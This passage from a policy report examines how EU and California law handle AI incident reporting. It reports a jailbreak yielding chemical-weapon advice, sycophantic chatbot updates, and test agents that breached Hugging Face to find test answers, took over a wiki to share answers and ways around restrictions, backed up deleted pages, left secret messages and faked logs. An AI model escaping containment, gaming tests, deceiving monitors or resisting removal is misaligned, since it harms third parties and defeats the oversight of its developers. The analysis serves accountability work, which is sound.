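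Gomez and colleagues tried out a graded alternative for deciding when an AI incident calls for international action. It sorts incidents into three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard. Theft of model weights, loss of developer control and help with weapons of mass destruction lead to escalation even if no one has been harmed. For other incidents, the outcome depends partly on a severity scale, on which level 4 is severe and level 5 catastrophic. A near miss that exposes a weakness other systems share leads to an alert.

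The paper tests these rules on ten incidents, with mixed results for near misses. In one case, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm reached only level 2 or 3, but exploiting the exposure could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, and the near-miss rule correctly produced an alert. However, the rules discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the paper labels a near miss. They discard a case only if AI did not contribute enough to it or if none of the later tests applied. Even with automatic triggers, someone must still judge whether a case meets them.

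The most distinctive objection is that the reports could be dangerous. A government file of working methods for getting past weapons safeguards would be an obvious target for spies and terrorists, and every state that required such reports would hold another copy. SB 53 applies a need-to-know rule to reports about internal use. Reports about released products are exempt from public records requests, but no equally strict rule limits who inside the agency may read them.

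This is a good reason to keep the method secret, but not to hide the failure. A regulator usually needs to know which model was at fault, what kind of weapon was involved, how good the advice was, how many accounts tried the method and whether the fix works. It can ask to see the method at the company's offices. A report that leaves out the method is much less useful to a thief, and a secure channel for it is easier to build. Once the fault is fixed, the company could even tell the public that its biological safeguards had failed, and for how long, without explaining how. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding details to protect the public or its own reputation, so someone independent has to be able to see what it has withheld.

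A general duty to report every near miss would probably fail because there would be too many reports and the term is too vague. A narrower duty looks much more workable. Companies would promptly report a short list of events, such as a released model giving expert-level weapons help, and provide regular counts of everything else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that some reporting systems in other fields accept confidential or anonymised reports to encourage people to file. Companies might also want assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code's rule on this mentions only serious incidents, so a near-miss duty would need its own version.

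### A failure that someone finds and the company fixes

Suppose that on 1 June a chemist discovers a way to make a popular chatbot give expert-level advice on a chemical weapon. She emails the company and tells nobody else. The company reproduces the failure on 3 June and fixes it on 9 June. It searches its logs and finds no sign that anyone else used the method.

Neither law obliges the chemist to tell anyone. She could use the Cal OES portal, but she would have to explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and it is not one. Nobody stole the weights, nobody suffered harm, the company did not lose control of the model, and although the chemist tricked the chatbot, the chatbot did not deceive its developer. For the same reasons, the company has no incident to report to California, even under the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

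The failure probably wouldn't appear in the quarterly summary either, since the summary covers internal use and this was a public product. The company would have to notify the state only if it had committed to do so in its own safety framework. Under SB 53, the company would risk a penalty for a misleading statement if it claimed on 5 June that its safeguards reliably blocked weapons requests, but it could lawfully say nothing.

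In the EU, the failure is not a serious incident because it led to none of the Act's four harms. If the company has signed the Code, the failure looks like a near miss, and the company must decide whether it materially undermines the case for releasing the model. The company could hardly deny that it does if its Model Report relied on the safeguard that the chemist got past. If the company confirmed an updated report on Friday 10 July, the AI Office would have to receive it by Friday 17 July, more than six weeks after the chemist's email. The company could also argue that the fix had restored the original case for release. The AI Office might then learn of the failure only from the next six-monthly update, or not at all.

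Nobody has to warn other AI companies, whose chatbots may have the same weakness. The AI Office could warn them if it knew about the weakness, and the Code requires signatories to take account of relevant information the Office sends them. Nobody has to inform the public either. The Code limits how long a company can delay publication by independent evaluators it has admitted. The limit is normally 30 business days, but the delay can be longer if publication would materially increase the risk. Whether an uninvited outsider like the chemist has any such protection is a separate question.

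Now suppose that in August the police discover that someone used the method in May to poison a neighbour, who died. The company's log search had missed the conversation. In the EU, the company would have ten days to report once it learned that its model was involved, even though it had known about the flaw since June. In California, a single death would probably still fall below the threshold, so the company would not have to report it.

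## Harm that builds up across many users

Cumulative harm comes from effects that are often too slight or too uncertain to matter in one conversation. A chatbot might make some users a little more dependent on it, skew its advice on money or relationships, or lead employers to reject slightly more women than men. Hobbyists have little to post about such effects, because a single instance, such as one evening spent talking to a chatbot instead of a friend or one rejected job application, looks unremarkable.

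*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, argues that such effects can also compound within one person's life. Someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that the belief has shaped, possibly without noticing.

### Why no single case triggers a report

Most of these effects fall far below the thresholds in the EU AI Act and SB 53. Outside discrimination cases, neither law requires companies to add small harms together.

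Other effects are severe, but nobody can trace individual cases to the chatbot. Suppose 10 million people use a companion chatbot heavily for a year, and this raises their risk of a serious depressive illness from 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent. The chatbot caused 10,000 illnesses, but 1,010,000 of its users fell ill, and no doctor can tell which 10,000 would otherwise have stayed well. For the average patient, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is about 1 per cent. The European Commission's draft guidance requires a probable link between the system and the harm, so the company could examine every case honestly and report none.

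Some harms that build up across users may also fall outside the definition of an "incident". According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable may foster dependence while working as its maker planned. The draft also counts unexpected behaviour as an incident, but dependence would not be unexpected to a company that already knows its chatbot has this effect.

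### From a small rate to a large number

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which multiplied the percentages by roughly 800 million weekly users.

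| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. They count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

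OpenAI chose to publish these figures. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires a company to report such figures, however large, because they do not describe a death, an injury or any other listed event.

The number of people to whom ChatGPT responded badly would be more useful. OpenAI estimates that its latest update cut the rate of replies that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, but it does not give the rate before the update. The weekly number of people could have fallen from 120,000 to 42,000 if ChatGPT had been responding badly to one in ten of the 1.2 million, or from 1,200 to 420 if it had been responding badly to one in 1,000.

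Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring the chatbot's own conduct. They used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 per cent, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider this figure a lower bound because people may never return to the chat to say they regret following its advice.

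These estimates depend on another Claude model's judgement. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could often have confused "moderate" with "severe" and still met that standard. For privacy reasons, the study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person over the months that dependence may take to develop.

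### Whether heavy use does harm

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

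Even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study (regression coefficient for daily time 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and compulsive use (0.04). All four associations were very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the researchers randomised voice and topic, not how long participants used ChatGPT. Someone who became lonelier that month for another reason, such as a break-up, may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's preregistered research questions, which also concerned voice and topic. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not say whether ChatGPT or something else,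 such as the time of year, was responsible. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which participants spent three weeks either chatting daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a comparison. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships among the 183 participants. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

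That result is reassuring only about large effects. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial with about 90 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A much smaller effect could go unnoticed in the trial and still harm many people among hundreds of millions of users.

A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and sustained use went with lower well-being, mainly because these people spent less time with others in person. The indirect effects were small, about −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale.

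Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and the researchers' statistical adjustments cannot fully make up for the missing answers. That survey also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so the same pattern would appear if unhappy people stopped seeing friends and turned to chatbots.

Together these studies make it plausible that heavy use harms some people, but they do not establish how many. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to dependent users, notes that many studies link attachment to a chatbot with lower well-being, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness. If a company declined to report a rise in dependence because the cause was uncertain, current research would support its position.

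### The sycophancy episode as a counterexample

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best evidence that the public can notice a change that affects a whole population of users. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. No reporting law would have worked as fast. Even if the EU's reporting duty had been in force, it would have applied only once OpenAI knew of a serious injury, and OpenAI would then have had up to 15 days to report it.

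Outsiders would have had difficulty discovering the cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The model flattered people, fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions.

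The public noticed because the change was abrupt. Hundreds of millions of people shared one default personality, it changed within two days, and they remembered what it had been like the week before. But they may have noticed more slowly than the dates suggest. eWeek traced the problem to an earlier update on 27 March, and if that is right, complaints took about a month to become widespread.

When change is slow, users have no clear before and after to compare. Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose over the period, particularly after May 2025. They could not explain the rise, which might reflect a change in who gives feedback. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, and people rarely post complaints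 about a conversation they enjoyed.

Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update, but they did not show how much harm it had done. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people quit a job or sent an angry message because ChatGPT encouraged them to, and no reporting law would have required the company to make that estimate.

### Where the law covers patterns

Discrimination is the clearest case in which EU law treats a pattern as a reportable event. The Commission gives the example of a biased recruitment system. If such a system passed 100 of every 1,000 male applicants but only 70 of every 1,000 equally qualified women, about 30 of the 930 rejected women would have lost their place because of the bias. None of the 930 could tell whether she was one of the 30, but the provider wouldn't need to know either, because the unequal treatment is itself the infringement.

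This rule covers only high-risk systems, and companies will probably not have to follow it before December 2027. It also leaves out skewed advice. If a general chatbot suggested slightly lower salary demands to women than to men, it could affect women's pay more than any one recruitment tool. Only the duty on providers of the most capable models could apply to this case, and a company could argue that advice users can ignore does not infringe anyone's rights.

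The Act's category of "widespread infringement" may fit this kind of harm better, because it protects collective interests such as public health, and emotional dependence among millions of people could well be a public health problem. But an infringement requires a breach of EU law, and making a chatbot pleasant to talk to does not obviously breach any. The Commission's draft would also require the event to be a serious incident, which again raises all the difficulties of tracing harm to the chatbot.

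The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, fits cumulative harm much better because its duties apply even when no incident has occurred. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". According to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can receive this status, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being.

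OpenAI will therefore have to consider ChatGPT's effects on its users as a population, whether or not anyone has traced a particular illness to it. The company must also undergo independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that approved researchers will be able to request data for studies of systemic risk. Usage records could help them avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys, such as people's poor memory of how long they spend chatting.

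These duties may cover only part of ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a search engine, and the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users there. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the designation does not appear to settle whether it is one. If OpenAI has to assess only search, it could fulfil that duty by studying the quality of its sources, without examining emotional dependence.

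The designation also leaves out smaller services. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to come under these rules, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). Companion apps may have far fewer users but more intense use. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. A threshold based on the number of users doesn't account for time spent.

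### Regular statistics instead of incident reports

A more direct solution would require large chatbot companies to report the same few rates at regular intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A quarterly report could give the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, the share of those users who got a bad reply, and the share of all users who show signs of dependence. Separate figures for each model, for minors and for the heaviest users would make a problem easier to locate. California's SB 243 will require an annual count of crisis referrals, which is a start, but the count won't cover bad replies.

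OpenAI's October 2025 figures show that a company can calculate such rates, and doing so does not require anyone to hand over transcripts. Sharma and colleagues produced theirs with a tool that summarises groups of conversations without revealing individual ones, so the privacy objection is weaker here than for human review of flagged accounts.

A more serious objection is that companies choose the measures. OpenAI defined what counts as a bad reply and built the software that detects one. Experts don't always agree on which replies are bad either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The results also depend on the comparison. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the new GPT-5 followed the company's rules 92 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5. When clinicians compared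 the new model with GPT-4o, they found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies, a much smaller improvement.

A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the measures itself. It could draw on *CoMPASS*, which offers a standard set of long conversations in which the user withdraws from other people and becomes almost wholly dependent on the chatbot. Anyone could run the same test on every company's model. The scenarios are deliberately extreme, though, so a model could pass and still encourage milder dependence in a much larger group of users. Companies might also train their models to do well on the test.

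Fixed measures can also miss new problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's launch tests did not track sycophancy, so a quarterly report based on them would not have shown it. Companies would still need to search for faults that nobody has defined in advance, as Sheahan describes, and a useful report would include what they found.

Measurement methods sometimes have to change, which makes it hard to compare one year with the next. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable. If 0.10 per cent of users are planning suicide and the software wrongly flags another 0.05 per cent, the reported rate is 0.15 per cent. If a new version wrongly flags 0.08 per cent, the reported rate rises by a fifth, even though the share of users planning suicide is the same. The usual remedy is to run the old and new methods on the same conversations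 for a while and publish both results.

The missing baseline is harder to fix. Nobody knows how many of the 1.2 million people would have been planning suicide that week if ChatGPT did not exist, so the figure alone cannot show whether the chatbot makes things better or worse. The rate could also rise because more people in distress had started using ChatGPT, perhaps because it had become better at helping them. Comparing quarters would reveal a sudden change but not its cause.

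Companies can identify the cause of some changes because they control which users get which model. Before a launch, OpenAI gives an update to a small number of users and compares them with others, but in April 2025 it compared ratings, preferences and usage patterns, not distress. To detect a rise in signs of suicidal planning from 0.15 to 0.165 per cent of users in one week, a company would need about 1.1 million people in each group by the usual statistical conventions. Most researchers could not study nearly that many people, but the two groups together would be less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

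Researchers have already randomised a chatbot's behaviour on a smaller scale. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user over 20 daily sessions. A company could similarly randomise which users receive an update it already planned to launch, and stop if the group with the new model did worse. This would measure only the difference between the two versions, not the effect of having a chatbot at all. A reporting duty would have to cover every such comparison, because a company that could choose which results to file would have a reason to leave out the bad ones.

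## Harm to people and organisations that never used the chatbot

Third parties harmed through someone else's chatbot use have no chat log to search and may not know that AI played any part. The company may see the conversation without learning what happened to the third party, as with the gift-card plea that ChatGPT polished for a user.

The public did catch one large case. In January 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation into reports of "rampant" sexually explicit material on the social network X that depicted people without their consent (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Users had made it with xAI's Grok model. Because the material was on a public site, strangers could recognise the harm at a glance and complain. If someone shared similar images only in a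 private group, the person pictured might never find out.

A report from xAI could have given the number of images and of people shown in them, which outsiders cannot easily count. SB 53 would not have required such a report, because none of its four categories resembles this harm. In the EU, the closest reportable outcome is a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and the people pictured could argue that the images violated their privacy and dignity.

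AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks, can harm third parties without any user involved. In 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing got onto other organisations' systems. No customer was in these conversations, so nobody outside the companies could post screenshots of them.

### What the agents reached

The best-documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside the platform for about two and a half days. They reached stored credentials and a working server, and opened five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for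 the test answers, and it found no effect on other customers' models or data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and told law enforcement. When it published a notice on 16 July, it did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attack had come from its own test. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), so a duty to report known incidents could not have produced a report from OpenAI during that week.

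Other organisations may have been affected too. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that the models had "accessed third-party systems", in the plural. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, puts the number of other platforms at four. However, software wrote that summary, and the figure needs better support.

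The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complains that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. This is fair for events inside OpenAI, where outsiders have seen only what the company let them see, but too strong overall, because Hugging Face published its own reconstruction.

Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the production systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It apparently did so because another company's failure, the Hugging Face break-in, had become public. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. If each incident involved a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them, so Anthropic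 needed a much larger search to be likely to find them.

The DseWiki incident did less obvious damage. DseWiki is a German website where programmers share notes, and it had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. In May OpenAI's agents began using it to pass one another answers to timed research tasks. They also shared ways around their own restrictions, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. According to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July.

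A wiki moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents created backups in response. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives a somewhat different count of about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, and dates the first successful post to 24 May. The burden fell on whoever had to clean up the site, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything.

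The public learned of this on 4 September from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had probably known for much longer. Visitors from its San Francisco network first appeared on the site on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and SiliconANGLE reports that the editing stopped the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything. The same article credits outside researchers, not OpenAI, with finding the incident, which is hard to reconcile with the June visits.

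OpenAI explains that it has "treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment here means a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, but it regarded the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research. A company that sorts events this way can know all the facts of an incident without passing them to the staff who file reports.

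RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download shared code, so interference with it could affect many people who have never heard of it. Independent researchers disclosed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used the registry but described their tasks as harmless, and could not confirm the attempted exploit. Whether the agents attempted it matters for reporting, because a regulator would not need to know about an agent that only downloaded public files.

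OpenAI's agents also reached Australian government websites. The incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June. California's lawyers cite the Australian sites in a lawsuit against OpenAI, but much less is public about what the agents did there than about what they did on the wiki. In late September OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on the websites of two American agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A spokesman said OpenAI had notified the affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

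### Hugging Face under the two laws

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the break-in with the criteria in SB 53 and the EU's definition of a serious incident.

| Law | Category | Does it cover the break-in? |
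|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, causing death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk that materialises | No. There is no sign of mass casualties or of $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 | Loss of control, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| SB 53 | Deception of the developer | Arguable |
| EU | (a) Death or serious harm to health | No |
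| EU | (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Very unlikely. Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days |
| EU | (c) Breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | Unlikely. The datasets seem to have held test material, not personal data |
| EU | (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful. Nobody has reported destroyed data or equipment |

Snow's conclusion is clearly right for three of SB 53's categories. The deception category is harder to judge, and he spoke before the best evidence on it was public. In late August METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. An agent that falsifies its logs is deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed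 this test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly by applying it to the whole test.

The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were looking for test answers, opened five datasets and did no lasting damage. The state could argue that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without human oversight, and that about 700 agents had just done both. Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI is the first to decide whether to file.

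State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though that is his own reading of a bill that was vetoed. Californian regulators could learn of the break-in without a report, because both companies had published accounts of it by the time of the hearing. But the agents' deception became public only because OpenAI chose to admit outside investigators.

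The EU's definition does not clearly cover the break-in either. The Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits it better, and OpenAI has signed the whole Code. OpenAI notified the AI Office. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*.

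The two companies did this days before the AI Office gained the power to fine them. The duty to report may have had some effect even without penalties, or the companies may just have wanted officials to hear the news from them rather than from the press.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applied, because it exempts testing before release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI's account partly supports this conclusion, since it names an unreleased research model as the main cause, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, was also involved.

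According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has since said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but considers that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That position would make the dispute less important, and it suits third-party harm well because an agent that has damaged an outside company has by definition left the test.

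This is an official's interpretation, so a company could challenge it in court. It may also not cover some incidents outside the EU. For example, an agent that reached only an Australian government portal would have no obvious effect on the EU market, so the AI Office might not be entitled to a report about it.

### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident to the EU. When a journalist asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "in this case" the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією*. EFE and The Next Web also took the report to be about the wiki. But on 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident and not the wiki one.

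Both versions may come from the same remarks. Euractiv links its sentence to its earlier article on the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and The Next Web attributes those words to Regnier in its account of the filing. Euractiv may have understood him to mean the Hugging Face report. Or Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI failed to report the wiki when it first learned of it, which would be consistent with a later filing.

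OpenAI had very probably filed a report on the wiki by 7 September. Regnier was answering a direct question about the wiki, several outlets took his answer to be about it, and the Commission's confirmation to Euractiv concerned a different event, RubyGems. Regnier refused to say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it only after the Nightingale collective had published, it came too late to be how the Commission learned of the incident.

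The Commission said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. The wiki filing weakens that inference, because OpenAI apparently reported an event in which nobody had shown any theft or measurable damage. OpenAI may have left the RubyGems incident unreported because it did not accept that its agents had attacked anything, or because it had not finished checking. Without a report, a regulator cannot tell which of these is true, or whether the company ignored its duty.

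### Who found the wiki and RubyGems incidents

Outside researchers, rather than official reports, exposed both incidents to the public, and they found them without testing a chatbot. The agents had left their conversation in a wiki's edit history, which anyone can read, so the researchers could study it without OpenAI's permission. Their report led volunteers to look for more, and they soon found other sites that agents had used, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) and Fortune (2026) describe.

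Outsiders searching this way could count the posts but could not establish from the wiki alone what instructions the agents had or what OpenAI's staff knew. *Incident 1668*, a public AI Incident Database entry about the wiki, notes that OpenAI disputed calling the activity hacking and had not seen the researchers' report before publication. Outsiders also depend on public traces, so they could not have discovered Anthropic's three incidents by searching the open web if the only records were in Anthropic's test logs and on the victims' servers.

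Evidence of this kind can also disappear when moderators delete spam or companies overwrite logs. According to act legal, the Commission wants providers to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because by the time they notice one, that information is often scattered and easily lost. DseWiki's edit history happened to preserve the pages that the moderator had deleted. If a small organisation wiped a compromised server, researchers would have nothing to find, and the AI company's own records would be the only ones left.

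### What European officials did next

The AI Office's formal requests for information of 29 August are binding, and Mondaq explains that providers of general-purpose models can be fined for incomplete or misleading replies. The Office can send a request whether or not an event meets the definition of a serious incident, so requests are useful when a company has decided not to file an incident report.

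In October Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, mentioned to the Act's scientific panel incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

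On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Office was asking for these basic facts more than three months after the companies had first told it about their incidents.

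Virkkunen explained why on 9 November. She confirmed that the companies had filed reports but said that the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is unusually direct evidence on the first of the four conditions, because she is the official who receives the reports. She has some interest in blaming the companies for the gap, but OpenAI's own account of Hugging Face also describes a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

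Virkkunen described the EU's questions as a first step and said the Commission could still open an investigation, though press reports have already called the questions an investigation. By mid-October the Commission had not found that either company broke the Act and had imposed no penalty.

A harmed organisation has little formal part in this process. The Act gives businesses that build a model into their own products ("downstream providers") a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. DseWiki was not using OpenAI's model, so it would not have that right. Its moderator could still write to the Office, but would first have to work out whose agents were editing the site.

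### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta found out more through his general legal powers than the state had learned through SB 53. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September, and by 1 October he had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about other cybersecurity incidents and risks. He did not have to show that any event met SB 53's definition to issue the subpoena.

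On 16 November California's attorney general sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators about more than 80. If that is right, the public knew of about a third at most.

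The figure of 80 counts occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of agents during testing. It is not a count of successful attacks, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company. No court has tested the allegation, and the state has a reason to choose the broadest count. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI did not give detailed information on dozens of the incidents. So even an investigator with a subpoena had the number without a full account of the incidents.

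OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The second point has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, and a company that searches its logs and admits what it finds can look worse than one that does neither. If disclosure too often leads to lawsuits, other companies may search less.

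The state alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took a week to learn of a break-in, and the delay now came from the people responding to the alarm.

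The lawsuit claims public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state seeks an order changing how OpenAI operates and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the order could well matter more to OpenAI than the money.

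The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also examining several AI companies, and Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states seeking information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Members of Congress had demanded records with little success. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for compulsory rules. The comparison supports the case for such rules, although OpenAI had also signed a European code that commits it to filing incident reports.

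### Telling the victims

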